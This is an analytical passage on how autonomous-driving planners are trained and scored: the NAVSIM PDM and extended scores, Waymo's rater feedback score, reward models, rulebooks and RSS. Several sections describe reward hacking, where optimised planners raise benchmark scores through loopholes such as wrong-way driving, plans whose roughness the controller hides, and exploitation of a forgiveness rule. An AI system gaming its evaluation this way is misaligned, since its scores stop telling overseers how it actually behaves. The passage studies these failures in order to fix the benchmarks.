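Here $d_{\text{vehicle}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance past the edge of the road, negative while the car is on the road. The clip keeps the second part between −2 and 0. A car therefore starts to lose points when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge.

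The team compared four policies, all trained on the most dangerous tenth of the recordings. The closed-loop imitation policy learned to make its driving hard to distinguish from a human's.

| Training | Failures, most dangerous 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
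| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the most dangerous scenarios, the combination cut failures by 38 per cent compared with closed-loop imitation. Across all scenarios, it did no better and covered less distance. The reward had no term for progress. Adding a small progress term recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse.

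The reward had other gaps. It deducted 1 point for each step in contact with another vehicle, whatever the speed, so a scrape in a car park was penalised as heavily per step as a motorway crash. It also had no term for keeping to the correct lane. When the researchers examined 40 failures from each policy, 7 of the combined policy's failures were collisions after it moved into another lane, compared with none for closed-loop imitation. In another 15, a recorded vehicle hit the car because the recording could not react to it, so some of the failures were due to the simulator.

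Later systems use rewards with more terms. *PerlAD* (2026) scores collisions, lane-keeping, progress and distance, and its simulated traffic reacts to the car. Adding the collision and lane-keeping terms improved driving in its closed-loop tests. *AXE* (2026) trains its network first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in AlpaSim. During reinforcement learning, a collision or a departure from the road ends the drive and incurs a fixed penalty. During imitation, the network also learns to predict collisions, road-keeping and progress, which are components of the NAVSIM benchmark's score.

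Training by reward after imitation can also undo some of what the policy learned from people. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) reports that such policies can drift until they perform worse than they did before the reward training, even when engineers keep an imitation term in the objective. It proposes training by imitation and by reward in parallel instead. Engineers still have to write the reward, and a mistake in its weights can cause the same faults as in a policy trained by reward alone.

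## Benchmark scores used as training targets

Many research teams don't write a reward of their own. They train on the formula that a benchmark already uses to score planners, so the same formula serves as training objective and test. A widely used one comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. In each of its 12,146 main test scenes, a planner proposes a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulated car follows the proposal while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and the Predictive Driver Model (PDM) score rates the result from 0 to 1:

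$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

*CodeWAM* (2026) gives definitions of most of the terms:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits an object and 0 if it hits another road user.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the whole car stays on the drivable surface.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, relative to a hand-written reference planner and capped at 1.
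- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car never comes too close in time to a collision.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, turning and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits.

A car that gets 0.8 for progress and 1 for everything else scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.917. If it also hits a cyclist, it scores 0, so progress can't offset a crash the way it did under the CARLA reward. A parked car that causes no collision scores 7/12, or 0.583, in a scene where the reference planner moves. The formula therefore ranks staying parked above crashing, unlike seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues checked. But the formula still permits far too much risk. If a successful drive scores 1, a car that crashes in 5 of every 12 scenes has the same expected score as one that stays parked.

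Training on the formula takes little compute, because a computer can score any trajectory in a recorded scene without rendering new camera images. Some teams use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Others calculate the scores of thousands of candidate trajectories in advance, train a network to predict those scores from the sensor data, and have the car take the candidate with the highest predicted score. The recorded human drivers score 94.8 out of 100, according to *TerraTransfer++* (2026). Almost all of the points they lose are for progress, so a planner can beat them only by covering more distance.

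### Planners before and after optimisation

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined whether driving improves along with the score once developers optimise for it. They ran released versions of seven planners on NAVSIM without retraining them. Developers had trained five of the planners first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with the PDM score or something close to it as the reward. The sixth, GTRS-Dense, had switched from expert examples to predicted scores. The seventh, TOAD, leaves its network unchanged and searches for a trajectory with a higher predicted score each time it plans.

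| Planner | PDM score | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
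| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.985 → 0.981 | 0.875 → 0.866 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.849 → 0.840 | 0.39 → 0.25 |

The PDM score includes none of the last three measures. A car fails lane keeping when it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for two seconds outside junctions. Heading jitter, in radians, is the total wobble in the planned heading over the eight points of a plan. ReCogDrive-2B's score rose by 0.042 while its jitter more than tripled. Lane keeping got worse in six of the seven planners, though often only slightly. Three of the changes in the table are too small to distinguish from chance: Qwen-Drive's in direction, GTRS-Dense's in jitter and TOAD's in the score.

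NoRD is a counterexample. Its score rose more than any other planner's, and it also got better at keeping to its lane, driving in the right direction and planning a steady course. But its final score of 0.846 is still below every other planner's starting score. Much of its gain came from fewer plain errors. The share of scenes in which it neither left the road nor hit another road user rose from 81.7 to 92.3 per cent, while its progress in those scenes barely changed. This would fit the pattern Karwowski and colleagues described, in which training on a proxy helps at first and does harm only later.

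### Driving against traffic without losing points

Zhu and colleagues identified three blind spots in the PDM score. The simplest is that the score gives no weight to whether a car drives in the right direction, although NAVSIM measures this. To test the effect, the researchers took plans that followed the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres at the same speed. They kept 42 pairs in which both plans passed the collision and road checks and matched closely on everything else in the score.

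The shifted plans travelled an average of 8.80 metres against traffic. Their mean score differed from that of the correct plans by about 0.00002, and the sign suggests that the shifted plans scored higher. If direction had been a multiplier like NC, they would have lost 0.797.

NoRD's improvement shows that a zero weight allows wrong-way driving but doesn't cause it. TOAD's search shows how optimisation can lead to it. In 450 difficult scenes, one round of search raised the actual PDM score of the candidate with the highest predicted score by 0.008, but lowered its direction compliance from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD doesn't simply use that candidate. Its search also penalises discomfort and departures from the original plan, and the trajectories it chose kept to the correct direction more often.

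### Pass marks and a smoothing controller

The second blind spot comes from the thresholds that make the comfort score either 1 or 0. Plans failed on comfort in only 0.14 per cent of the NAVSIM evaluations, so it hardly ever affects a ranking. One of the six comfort checks can never fail, because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always recorded as zero. Among 800 candidate plans from the optimised DiffusionDrive, two or more tied for the best score in 274 of the 450 difficult scenes. These ties involved 147 plans on average, and the tied plans ranged from almost steady to violently zigzagging.

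Changes below a threshold may not matter much to passengers. On a different benchmark, nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised a planner's average peak jerk along the road from 0.77 to 0.90 metres per second cubed, well below NAVSIM's limit of 4.13 for the same quantity. The optimised DiffusionDrive also kept between 65 and 98 per cent of its lead over the earlier version when Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass mark for comfort with three graded versions.

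The third blind spot is that NAVSIM scores only the simulated car's motion, not the plan itself. A tracking controller repeatedly picks the steering and acceleration that keep the car near the planned path without abrupt inputs, which smooths out much of a rough plan. In ReCogDrive-2B, reinforcement learning raised the average peak acceleration in the plans from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Smoothing DiffusionDrive's optimised plans before the controller received them removed at least 70 per cent of their heading jitter but changed the average score by less than 0.01.

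Real cars also have tracking controllers, and Zhu and colleagues accept that a benchmark has not failed just because a planner and controller work well together. A rough plan becomes a problem if the score gain disappears when a different controller carries it out.

### Gains that reverse

The researchers tested this in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. They chose 288 scenes from a set built around another planner's failures. In each scene, the planner being tested made a new plan every half-second for four seconds. In one condition, NAVSIM's controller drove a simulated car along the plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car directly to the position and speed that the plan gave for half a second later. Traffic, scoring, random seeds and each planner's first plan were the same in both conditions.

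| Planner | PDM score with the controller | PDM score with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

Reinforcement learning improved the results of Qwen-Drive and both sizes of ReCogDrive with the controller, but worsened them with playback. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller and rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

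Playback is the less realistic method, since a real car can't jump to a planned speed, so the reversal is poor evidence that optimisation would make these planners drive worse on a road. It is much better evidence that their gains depended on NAVSIM's controller. A manufacturer with a different controller would have to retest the planners with it. The experiment covered four-second drives in difficult scenes, with traffic that did not react.

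Training may have let the plans become rough because the controller hid the roughness, which then lowered scores under playback. Zhu and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not establish it, because they compared finished planners and never varied the controller during training. Some of their results also don't fit a simple version of it. When Qwen-Drive's optimised version made one plan and followed it for the full four seconds, switching from the controller to playback lowered the score by only 0.005. On NAVSIM, Qwen-Drive's simulated car also followed the plans slightly more closely after reinforcement learning than before.

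The problem seems to involve repeated replanning. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83 per cent of the optimised Qwen-Drive's plans slowed the car between half a second and one second ahead, but the next plan raised the speed for the same moment by an average of 2.2 metres per second. For example, a plan might take a car from 5 metres per second to 7 after half a second, then down to 6. Playback sets the car's speed to 7, the next plan starts from there and rises to 8.5, and the car never reaches the planned slowdown. In one scene, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and left the road. In the main comparison, the controller reduced the average upward revision from 2.2 to 0.6 metres per second. This pattern describes how the cars left the road, but the researchers did not isolate it as the cause of the lower scores.

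NoRD and TOAD improved under both methods. NoRD chooses from a fixed list of trajectories taken from human driving, and TOAD uses penalties. Both approaches limit how far optimisation can move from ordinary driving, much like the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tested on the motorway merge. Nobody has repeated the comparison without these limits, so it is unknown whether they protected the gains.

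### Do high scores predict good closed-loop driving?

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA with reacting traffic. They calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings agree completely. The PDM score had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. Among its components, the correlation was 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The average distance from the human driver's position had a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners in a stricter version of the closed-loop test. A negative correlation is expected because lower distances are better, but with seven planners the result could easily be chance.

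The PDM score is clearly a better guide than distance from a recording. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on avoiding collisions, which left little difference to rank them by, so the low figure for that measure doesn't mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on the PDM score and fifth in closed-loop driving despite having the best results for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly. This is doubtful because they also say that the scoring protocol for these results reports slow driving separately. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the planners that moved ahead of it in the closed-loop ranking.

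With eight planners, one or two new results could change the correlations noticeably. The planners also differ in network size, sensors and training data, so a better-equipped planner may do well on both tests. A correlation across designs doesn't show that raising one design's score will improve its driving. The reversals for ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive are more direct evidence on that question.

### A broader score

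NAVSIM's second version introduced an extended score, EPDMS, which *SimWAM* (2026) writes as

$$\text{EPDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TLC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The new multipliers are driving direction (DDC) and obedience to traffic lights (TLC). LK is lane keeping. Two comfort terms replace the old one. HC includes the car's motion before the plan began, and EC checks whether successive plans agree. If the recorded human driver scored 0 on a term, the planner gets 1 for it, so the planner is not penalized, for example, for crossing a line where the human also had to cross it.

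The apparent gains were smaller when Zhu and colleagues applied the extended score to the same plans. ReCogDrive-2B's improvement shrank from 0.042 to 0.019, NoRD's from 0.108 to 0.097, and DiffusionDrive's from 0.029 to 0.003, which could be chance. They then ran NAVSIM's two-stage test, in which planners also have to plan from artificial starting positions. NoRD improved by 0.079, but neither ReCogDrive nor Qwen-Drive showed a clear overall gain. After reinforcement learning, the share of original scenes in which ReCogDrive-2B passed the check for agreement between successive plans fell from 76 to 33 per cent.

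Those planners had trained on the old score or something close to it, so the extended one was a fairly independent check. It stops being independent once developers train on it. Some evidence suggests that training on the new terms helps with the behaviour they cover. A version of TOAD whose search objective included direction raised direction compliance slightly, from 0.9933 to 0.9944, instead of lowering it. Its network and other weights had also changed, so the new term may not be the only reason.

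The direction term also has a gap. *FPD-Drive* (2026) reports that the term gives full marks for less than 2 metres of wrong-way travel, half marks for up to 6 metres and none beyond that. According to Zhu and colleagues, the scorer adds up the distance over a moving window of about a second and, in the extended score, ignores junctions. A car moving against traffic at 1.5 metres per second would therefore keep full marks however far it went. The best plans still tie in 269 of the 450 difficult scenes, compared with 274 before.

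### A planner that ignores other road users

*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger failure involving the forgiveness rule. A planner that receives no information about other road users and always drives straight ahead got an extended score of 79.6 out of 100, compared with 74.0 for the recorded human drivers and 67.1 for the reference planner.

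Before simulating a plan, NAVSIM's scorer solves a system of equations to estimate the car's speeds. The solver was unstable with the versions of the numerical software that the researchers installed by following NAVSIM's public instructions. In one example it returned a starting speed of −491 metres per second instead of 12.5. Simulated cars ended up kilometres from the road. The same calculation also failed for the human drivers' recorded trajectories, so the forgiveness rule gave almost every planner full marks for staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping to the lane. The simulated cars usually passed the collision checks as well, because they were so far from other road users.

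The researchers then changed one component at a time. Without the forgiveness rule, all the tested planners scored close to zero, which would have made the fault obvious. With the rule in place but a different solver, the planner that ignored traffic fell to last place on a set of 450 scenes. The unstable solver was an ordinary software fault, but the forgiveness rule was a specification gap that turned it into high scores, because the scorer could not distinguish a human driver's justified exception from a broken calculation.

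Wei and colleagues examined one combination of software and hardware. Published papers rarely list the versions of the numerical libraries they used, so nobody knows how many reported results the fault affected. Wei and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include a planner that can't detect traffic, since a score that ranks it above competent planners can't be measuring responses to other road users. NAVSIM's developers have separately corrected how the scorer applies the forgiveness rule, and *Vault* (2026) compares planners only when they were scored with the same version of the scorer.

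The forgiveness rule can also affect what planners learn when the system works normally. The software that prepares training data for GTRS-Dense scores 16,384 candidate trajectories in each scene. If the human driver failed a check, the software marks every candidate as passing it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, reran the software without the rule and found that the rule had erased differences between candidates in 10.9 per cent of 103,288 training scenes. Most of the erased labels concerned lane keeping. Where the rule applied to lane keeping, typically 14,391 of the 16,384 candidates had failed before the software changed their labels.

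Guo and colleagues then trained GTRS-Dense a little further on each set of labels. In test scenes where the rule applied, training on the unaltered labels improved lane keeping by 2.5 to 3.5 points but made successive plans less consistent. The extended score, calculated without the rule, did not distinguish the two versions. It's unclear which version is better, because the human driver had left the lane in most of these scenes, perhaps for a good reason.

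The broader score closes some gaps and creates new ones. A plan that drives fast against traffic now scores 0. However, each new term has its own thresholds, and the forgiveness rule was added because some terms were too strict. The new gaps seem narrower in normal use, though the audit shows that one could reverse a ranking when the software failed.

### Separate rewards for each sub-score

Multiplying the terms also hides information from a learner. A plan that hits a car scores 0 whether it would otherwise have been excellent or would also have left the road. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HAD*, argue that a single combined reward can lead to reward hacking, and their method trains a separate output of the network for each sub-score. It compares similar candidate trajectories on one measure at a time:

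$$\bar r_j^{(m)}=\frac{r_j^{(m)}-\text{mean of }r^{(m)}}{\text{standard deviation of }r^{(m)}}$$

Here $r_j^{(m)}$ is candidate $j$'s result on measure $m$, and the mean and standard deviation are over the group of similar candidates. If three of four candidates stay on the road and one doesn't, the three get about +0.58 each and the fourth gets about −1.73, even if all four hit something and have a PDM score of 0. The network can learn to stay on the road from scenes that would otherwise give no training signal.

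The planner's PDM score was 90.2, and its extended PDM score was 88.6. However, designers still have to choose weights to combine the measures, and the method can't reward behaviour that no sub-score covers. Some teams also train on measures that the benchmark doesn't count. For example, *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) uses driving direction in training, although the PDM score gives it no weight.

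Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, relied most heavily on the benchmark. They trained a planner on the extended score with no human trajectory to copy in any scene, although its 16,384 candidates came from clustering recorded drives. They in effect began to correct the score by leaving out the forgiveness rule during training and subtracting an extra 0.2 when successive plans disagreed too much.

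Both teams also tested their planners in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, and reported better results than earlier planners. Li and colleagues cite this as evidence that their planner is not merely "hacking" the open-loop reward. This is useful evidence because a plan that exploits the four-second format should do worse when its consequences accumulate. But HUGSIM's score consists of route completion and four terms that also appear in the extended score. It has no term for driving direction, so a planner that had learned to use the oncoming lane could still score well. A more independent check would need a measure that nobody had trained on, such as people's ratings of the driving.

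## Human ratings and written driving rules as specifications

Engineers can ask people to grade the driving, or write rules and state which take priority, instead of adding up weighted rewards. Researchers have compared both kinds of specification with human judgements and begun to train policies on them.

### How Waymo turns ratings into a score

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, presented 4,021 recordings of rare situations from Waymo's driving logs, such as a cyclist losing control or furniture lying in the road. Several responses to such a situation may be acceptable, so the distance between a plan and the recorded drive is a poor measure of quality. For part of the dataset, Waymo therefore had trained raters grade alternatives:

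1. The rater finds the moment when the event becomes visible and the car starts to respond.
2. Software proposes up to 64 five-second trajectories and narrows them down to about a dozen varied ones. The rater picks three, at least one of them good.
3. Each of the three starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and may deduct more when faults occur together.

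If these instructions are read literally, a trajectory whose only fault is a collision scores 8 points, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory. Most collisions would probably involve other faults too, such as a late reaction.

The rater feedback score compares a planner's trajectory with the three rated ones at 3 and 5 seconds. Each rated position has a rectangle around it. At 40 km/h or more, the rectangle extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres forwards and backwards at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. These limits shrink at lower speeds, to half at walking pace. A plan inside the rectangle earns the full rating $s$, and one outside it earns less:

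$$s\times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)},\qquad m=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{L_{\text{long}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{L_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

Here the $\Delta$'s are the plan's distances from the rated position, along and across the road, and the $L$'s are the limits. A plan at twice the limit gets a tenth of the rating. The best result from the three trajectories counts at each moment, and the score is the average over the two moments, with a minimum of 4.

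Suppose a rater gave 10 to a trajectory that brakes early and 6 to one that brakes late. At 3 seconds, a plan is 5 metres ahead of the early-braking trajectory, which would earn it $10\times0.1^{0.25}=5.6$, but it is inside the late-braking trajectory's rectangle, so it earns 6. At 5 seconds, it is inside the early-braking trajectory's rectangle and earns 10. Its score is the average, 8, although it followed neither trajectory throughout.

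In some situations, the rectangles are wide enough that a plan can pass a cyclist 0.9 metres closer than the rated trajectory did and still earn full marks. Because the minimum score is 4, a plan that hits the cyclist may score the same as a harmless one that resembles none of the three rated trajectories. A planner that scored 10 in 60 per cent of scenes and 4 in the rest would average 7.6, within the range of 7.5 to 8.0 that Xu and colleagues list for selected entries to Waymo's public challenge.

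Across 19 entries, the score was only mildly related to average distance from the recorded drive. To check the score, Xu and colleagues gave a planner training on rare situations, more cameras and a choice among several plans, all of which should help. Its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. This is reassuring, but having raters grade the planners' own trajectories would be a more direct check. The test is also open-loop, because realistic camera simulation would have required too many resources.

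### Closing two loopholes before training

Lu, Huang and colleagues wanted to use the rater feedback score as a reward. Their May 2026 paper, *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, describes two ways a policy could exploit it. The score ignores a plan's position at 1, 2 and 4 seconds, so the plan could swerve between checks and return in time for the next one. The score also takes the best of three results, which lets a policy optimize for whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to match in the training scenes.

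They changed the training reward and kept the original score for testing. The new reward checks the plan at every second from 1 to 5, and replaces the best result with a weighted average:

$$\sum_p w_p\,y_p\,d_p,\qquad w_p=\frac{e^{k y_p}}{\sum_q e^{k y_q}}$$

For rated trajectory $p$, $y_p$ is the rating and $d_p$ is the distance factor, which equals 1 inside the rectangle. A larger $k$ gives more weight to higher ratings. With ratings of 10, 7 and 4 and $k=0.3$, the weights are about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.11. A plan that matches only the best trajectory scores 6.4, and one that matches only the second scores 1.8. Under the original score they would get 10 and 7, which made the second-best trajectory much more attractive. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the policy can't change them by moving.

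The team trained the policy on 338 sequences and tested it on another 100. In each training scene, the policy proposed two trajectories for each of eight manoeuvres, such as turning left or slowing down, and learned from their relative rewards.

| Training reward | Highest test score |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 7.696 |
| Original score | 7.990 |
| Five moments, best result | 7.965 |
| Two moments, weighted average ($k=1$) | 8.147 |
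| Five moments, weighted average ($k=1$) | 8.130 |
| Five moments, weighted average ($k=0.3$) | 8.211 |

More than half of the total gain of 0.515 came from training on the original score, with its loopholes. Most of the rest came from the weighted average. Checking more moments made little difference, but the test had little chance of showing a benefit because it still ignores the plan's position at 1, 2 and 4 seconds. Finding out whether the first loophole mattered would require measuring the motion between the original checkpoints separately.

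Lu and colleagues also used the 100 test sequences to choose when to stop training, so the highest scores are somewhat inflated. Recorded human drivers score 8.13 on this measure. The final policy therefore roughly matches them at producing five-second plans that raters like, which is a much narrower achievement than driving as well as they do.

In one comparison, the policy proposed only the manoeuvre it considered most likely. Its score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.156, while its score on the test scenes fell from a peak of 7.864. The researchers call this reward hacking, but it looks more like a failure to generalise, since the same score fell on new scenes.

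### Reward models that stand in for raters

Reinforcement learning produces far more trajectories than people can grade, so some teams train a network to predict the grades. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents such a reward model, with about a billion parameters. The model takes the front camera image, the car's speed, the route instruction and a proposed trajectory, then outputs written reasoning and a set of scores.

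On 5,000 test samples, the model matched the reference labels 80.6 per cent of the time for collisions, 81.2 per cent for staying on the road, 99.9 per cent for following the route instruction and 97.6 per cent for legality. A simulator produced the collision and road labels, a distance threshold produced the instruction labels, and a larger vision-language model judged legality from images, so none of these figures measures agreement with people. Illegal trajectories were also fairly rare in the data, so a model that called every trajectory legal would have scored well on legality.

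The reward model helped only slightly in choosing among plans. Always picking the best of four plans would have raised one planner's PDM score from 90.3 to 93.0, but picking with the reward model raised it only to 90.5. The model's agreement with people will remain unknown until raters grade the same trajectories.

### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules in order of priority, though some pairs of rules may be unranked. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-priority rule that $y$ violates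 more than $x$ does. If every pair is ranked, the planner compares trajectories on the top rule and moves to the next only when they tie.

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line and no oncoming traffic. The car should leave the cyclist 1.5 metres of room. The weighted specification gives a penalty of 10 points for each metre short of that distance, 2 for each second over the line and 0.5 for each second of delay.

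| Option | Missing room | Time over the line | Delay | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.9 m | 0 s | 0 s | 9 |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 3 s | 0 s | 6 |
| Stay behind | 0 m | 0 s | 20 s | 10 |

The weighted specification makes the car cross the line. But if the cyclist is faster and the manoeuvre takes 5 seconds, the penalty for crossing is 10 points, and the car instead passes the cyclist with a gap of only 60 centimetres. A rulebook that ranks room for the cyclist highest never allows this when another option leaves enough room.

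The order of the other two rules also matters. If the line rule ranks above the delay rule, the car stays behind the cyclist however long that takes, and if the order is reversed, it crosses the line even to save one second. Most drivers would want something in between. Engineers can provide it by adding a rule against delays of more than, say, 10 seconds and ranking it above the line rule, while leaving the ordinary delay rule below. The car then waits out an 8-second delay but crosses to avoid a 20-second one, though somebody again has to choose the 10-second threshold.

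Weights can reproduce a ranking of rules exactly if each rule counts only as kept or broken, whatever the size of the violation. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives each rule a weight of $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of rules ranked below it. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds a larger penalty than breaking the other three together. If violations can be of any size, no fixed set of weights preserves the ranking, because a large enough violation of a lower rule, such as many seconds over the line, will outweigh a violation of a higher one, such as leaving too little room.

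A ranking can also settle ethical questions. Censi and colleagues gave a planner false input showing that two vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for it to stop. When the rule was to minimise the speed of any collision, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When avoiding at-fault collisions ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle coming the wrong way. The researchers argue that engineers should not make such choices alone, and that national and global regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability.

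### Comparing a rulebook with people's preferences

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested a rulebook against real people's judgements, whereas Preference-Based Reward Repair used simulated answers. They created 576 trajectories through 92 simulated traffic scenarios. They then recruited 65 people online, each with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, to watch pairs of videos and pick the more reasonable driving. The participants made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

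The rulebook could rank all but 118 of the pairs, and it agreed with the crowd's overall preference on 78.9 per cent of those it ranked. The median annotator agreed with that preference 84.1 per cent of the time. A gap of about 5 points is a good result for the rulebook, given that experts had written its 14 rules and their order without seeing the data.

People disagree about good driving, so no specification can match them all. In 180 of the pairs, or 11 per cent, the annotators split 60 to 40 or closer. One pair with pedestrians on a crossing divided them 13 to 7. But in 763 pairs, or 45 per cent, more than 90 per cent of the annotators made the same choice. A rulebook can enforce the priorities people agree on and leave others open. Learned models can also help find the disputed cases, because models trained on the annotators' overall choices tended to be more confident where the annotators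 agreed more. The correlation between confidence and agreement was 0.66 for logistic regression and 0.73 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

The study covered sunny weather on two simple maps, with no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs, so it can't show which ranking people would prefer in the cyclist case. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened. Annotators chose the better of two trajectories, so the one they preferred may still have been unacceptable.

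Chang and colleagues later checked 19 formal rules against the same dataset and reported that they aligned well with human judgements. They also point out that how engineers measure a violation can change which trajectory ranks higher. If one car is 0.9 metres too close to another vehicle for 1 second, and a second car is 0.3 metres too close for 10 seconds, the second car ranks higher when engineers measure the worst moment, but the first ranks higher when they add up the violation over all the seconds, by 0.9 to 3. Two rulebooks could therefore give "keep your distance" the same priority and still favour different driving because they measure violations differently.

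### A formula for safe following distance

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a more specific set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, a project page from the Arizona research consortium IAM, summarises its five rules in everyday terms. They include not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly, and treating right of way as something other drivers give.

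For the first rule, RSS calculates a minimum gap from a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes with at least some guaranteed force. The gap must cover the difference between their stopping distances:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the greatest acceleration during that time, $b_{\min}$ is the rear car's guaranteed braking and $b_{\max}$ is the front car's hardest braking. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with $\rho=1$ second, $a=2$, $b_{\min}=4$ and $b_{\max}=8$ metres per second squared. The rear car covers 21 metres before it responds and 60.5 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 25 metres. The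 minimum gap is

$$21+60.5-25=56.5\text{ metres}$$

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car can always brake at 6 metres per second squared or more, 36.3 metres is enough. If worn tyres reduce its braking to 3, it needs 76.7 metres, and a car that kept the original gap would be about 20 metres short. The formula also doesn't account for a front car that hits something and stops almost at once. Cautious assumptions lengthen the gap, and in dense traffic other drivers may keep moving into a gap of 56.5 metres, which is 2.8 seconds of travel.

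The reply is that RSS at least makes its assumptions explicit, so people can measure and debate them. IAM set out to choose parameter values for its safety measures from recordings of everyday driving in America. Such recordings show how people usually brake but contain few emergencies, so they are weaker evidence about the hardest braking to expect.

Censi and colleagues say that their two-vehicle example, in which avoiding at-fault collisions comes first, fully captures the concept behind RSS. The example captures the idea of responsibility, but a rulebook would need a separate rule for RSS's distance formula.

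### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

Traffic law relies on drivers to recognise when they should break a rule. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved almost into the opposite side of the road to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, which few people would object to. They also describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and interpret this as putting comfort above staying on the correct side. The depth of the puddle and the oncoming traffic determine whether that was reasonable.

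Rulebooks handle such exceptions better than absolute prohibitions do, because any rule can give way to a higher one. But the list has to include a rule that justifies the exception, such as one about obeying a police officer who waves traffic through a red light. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

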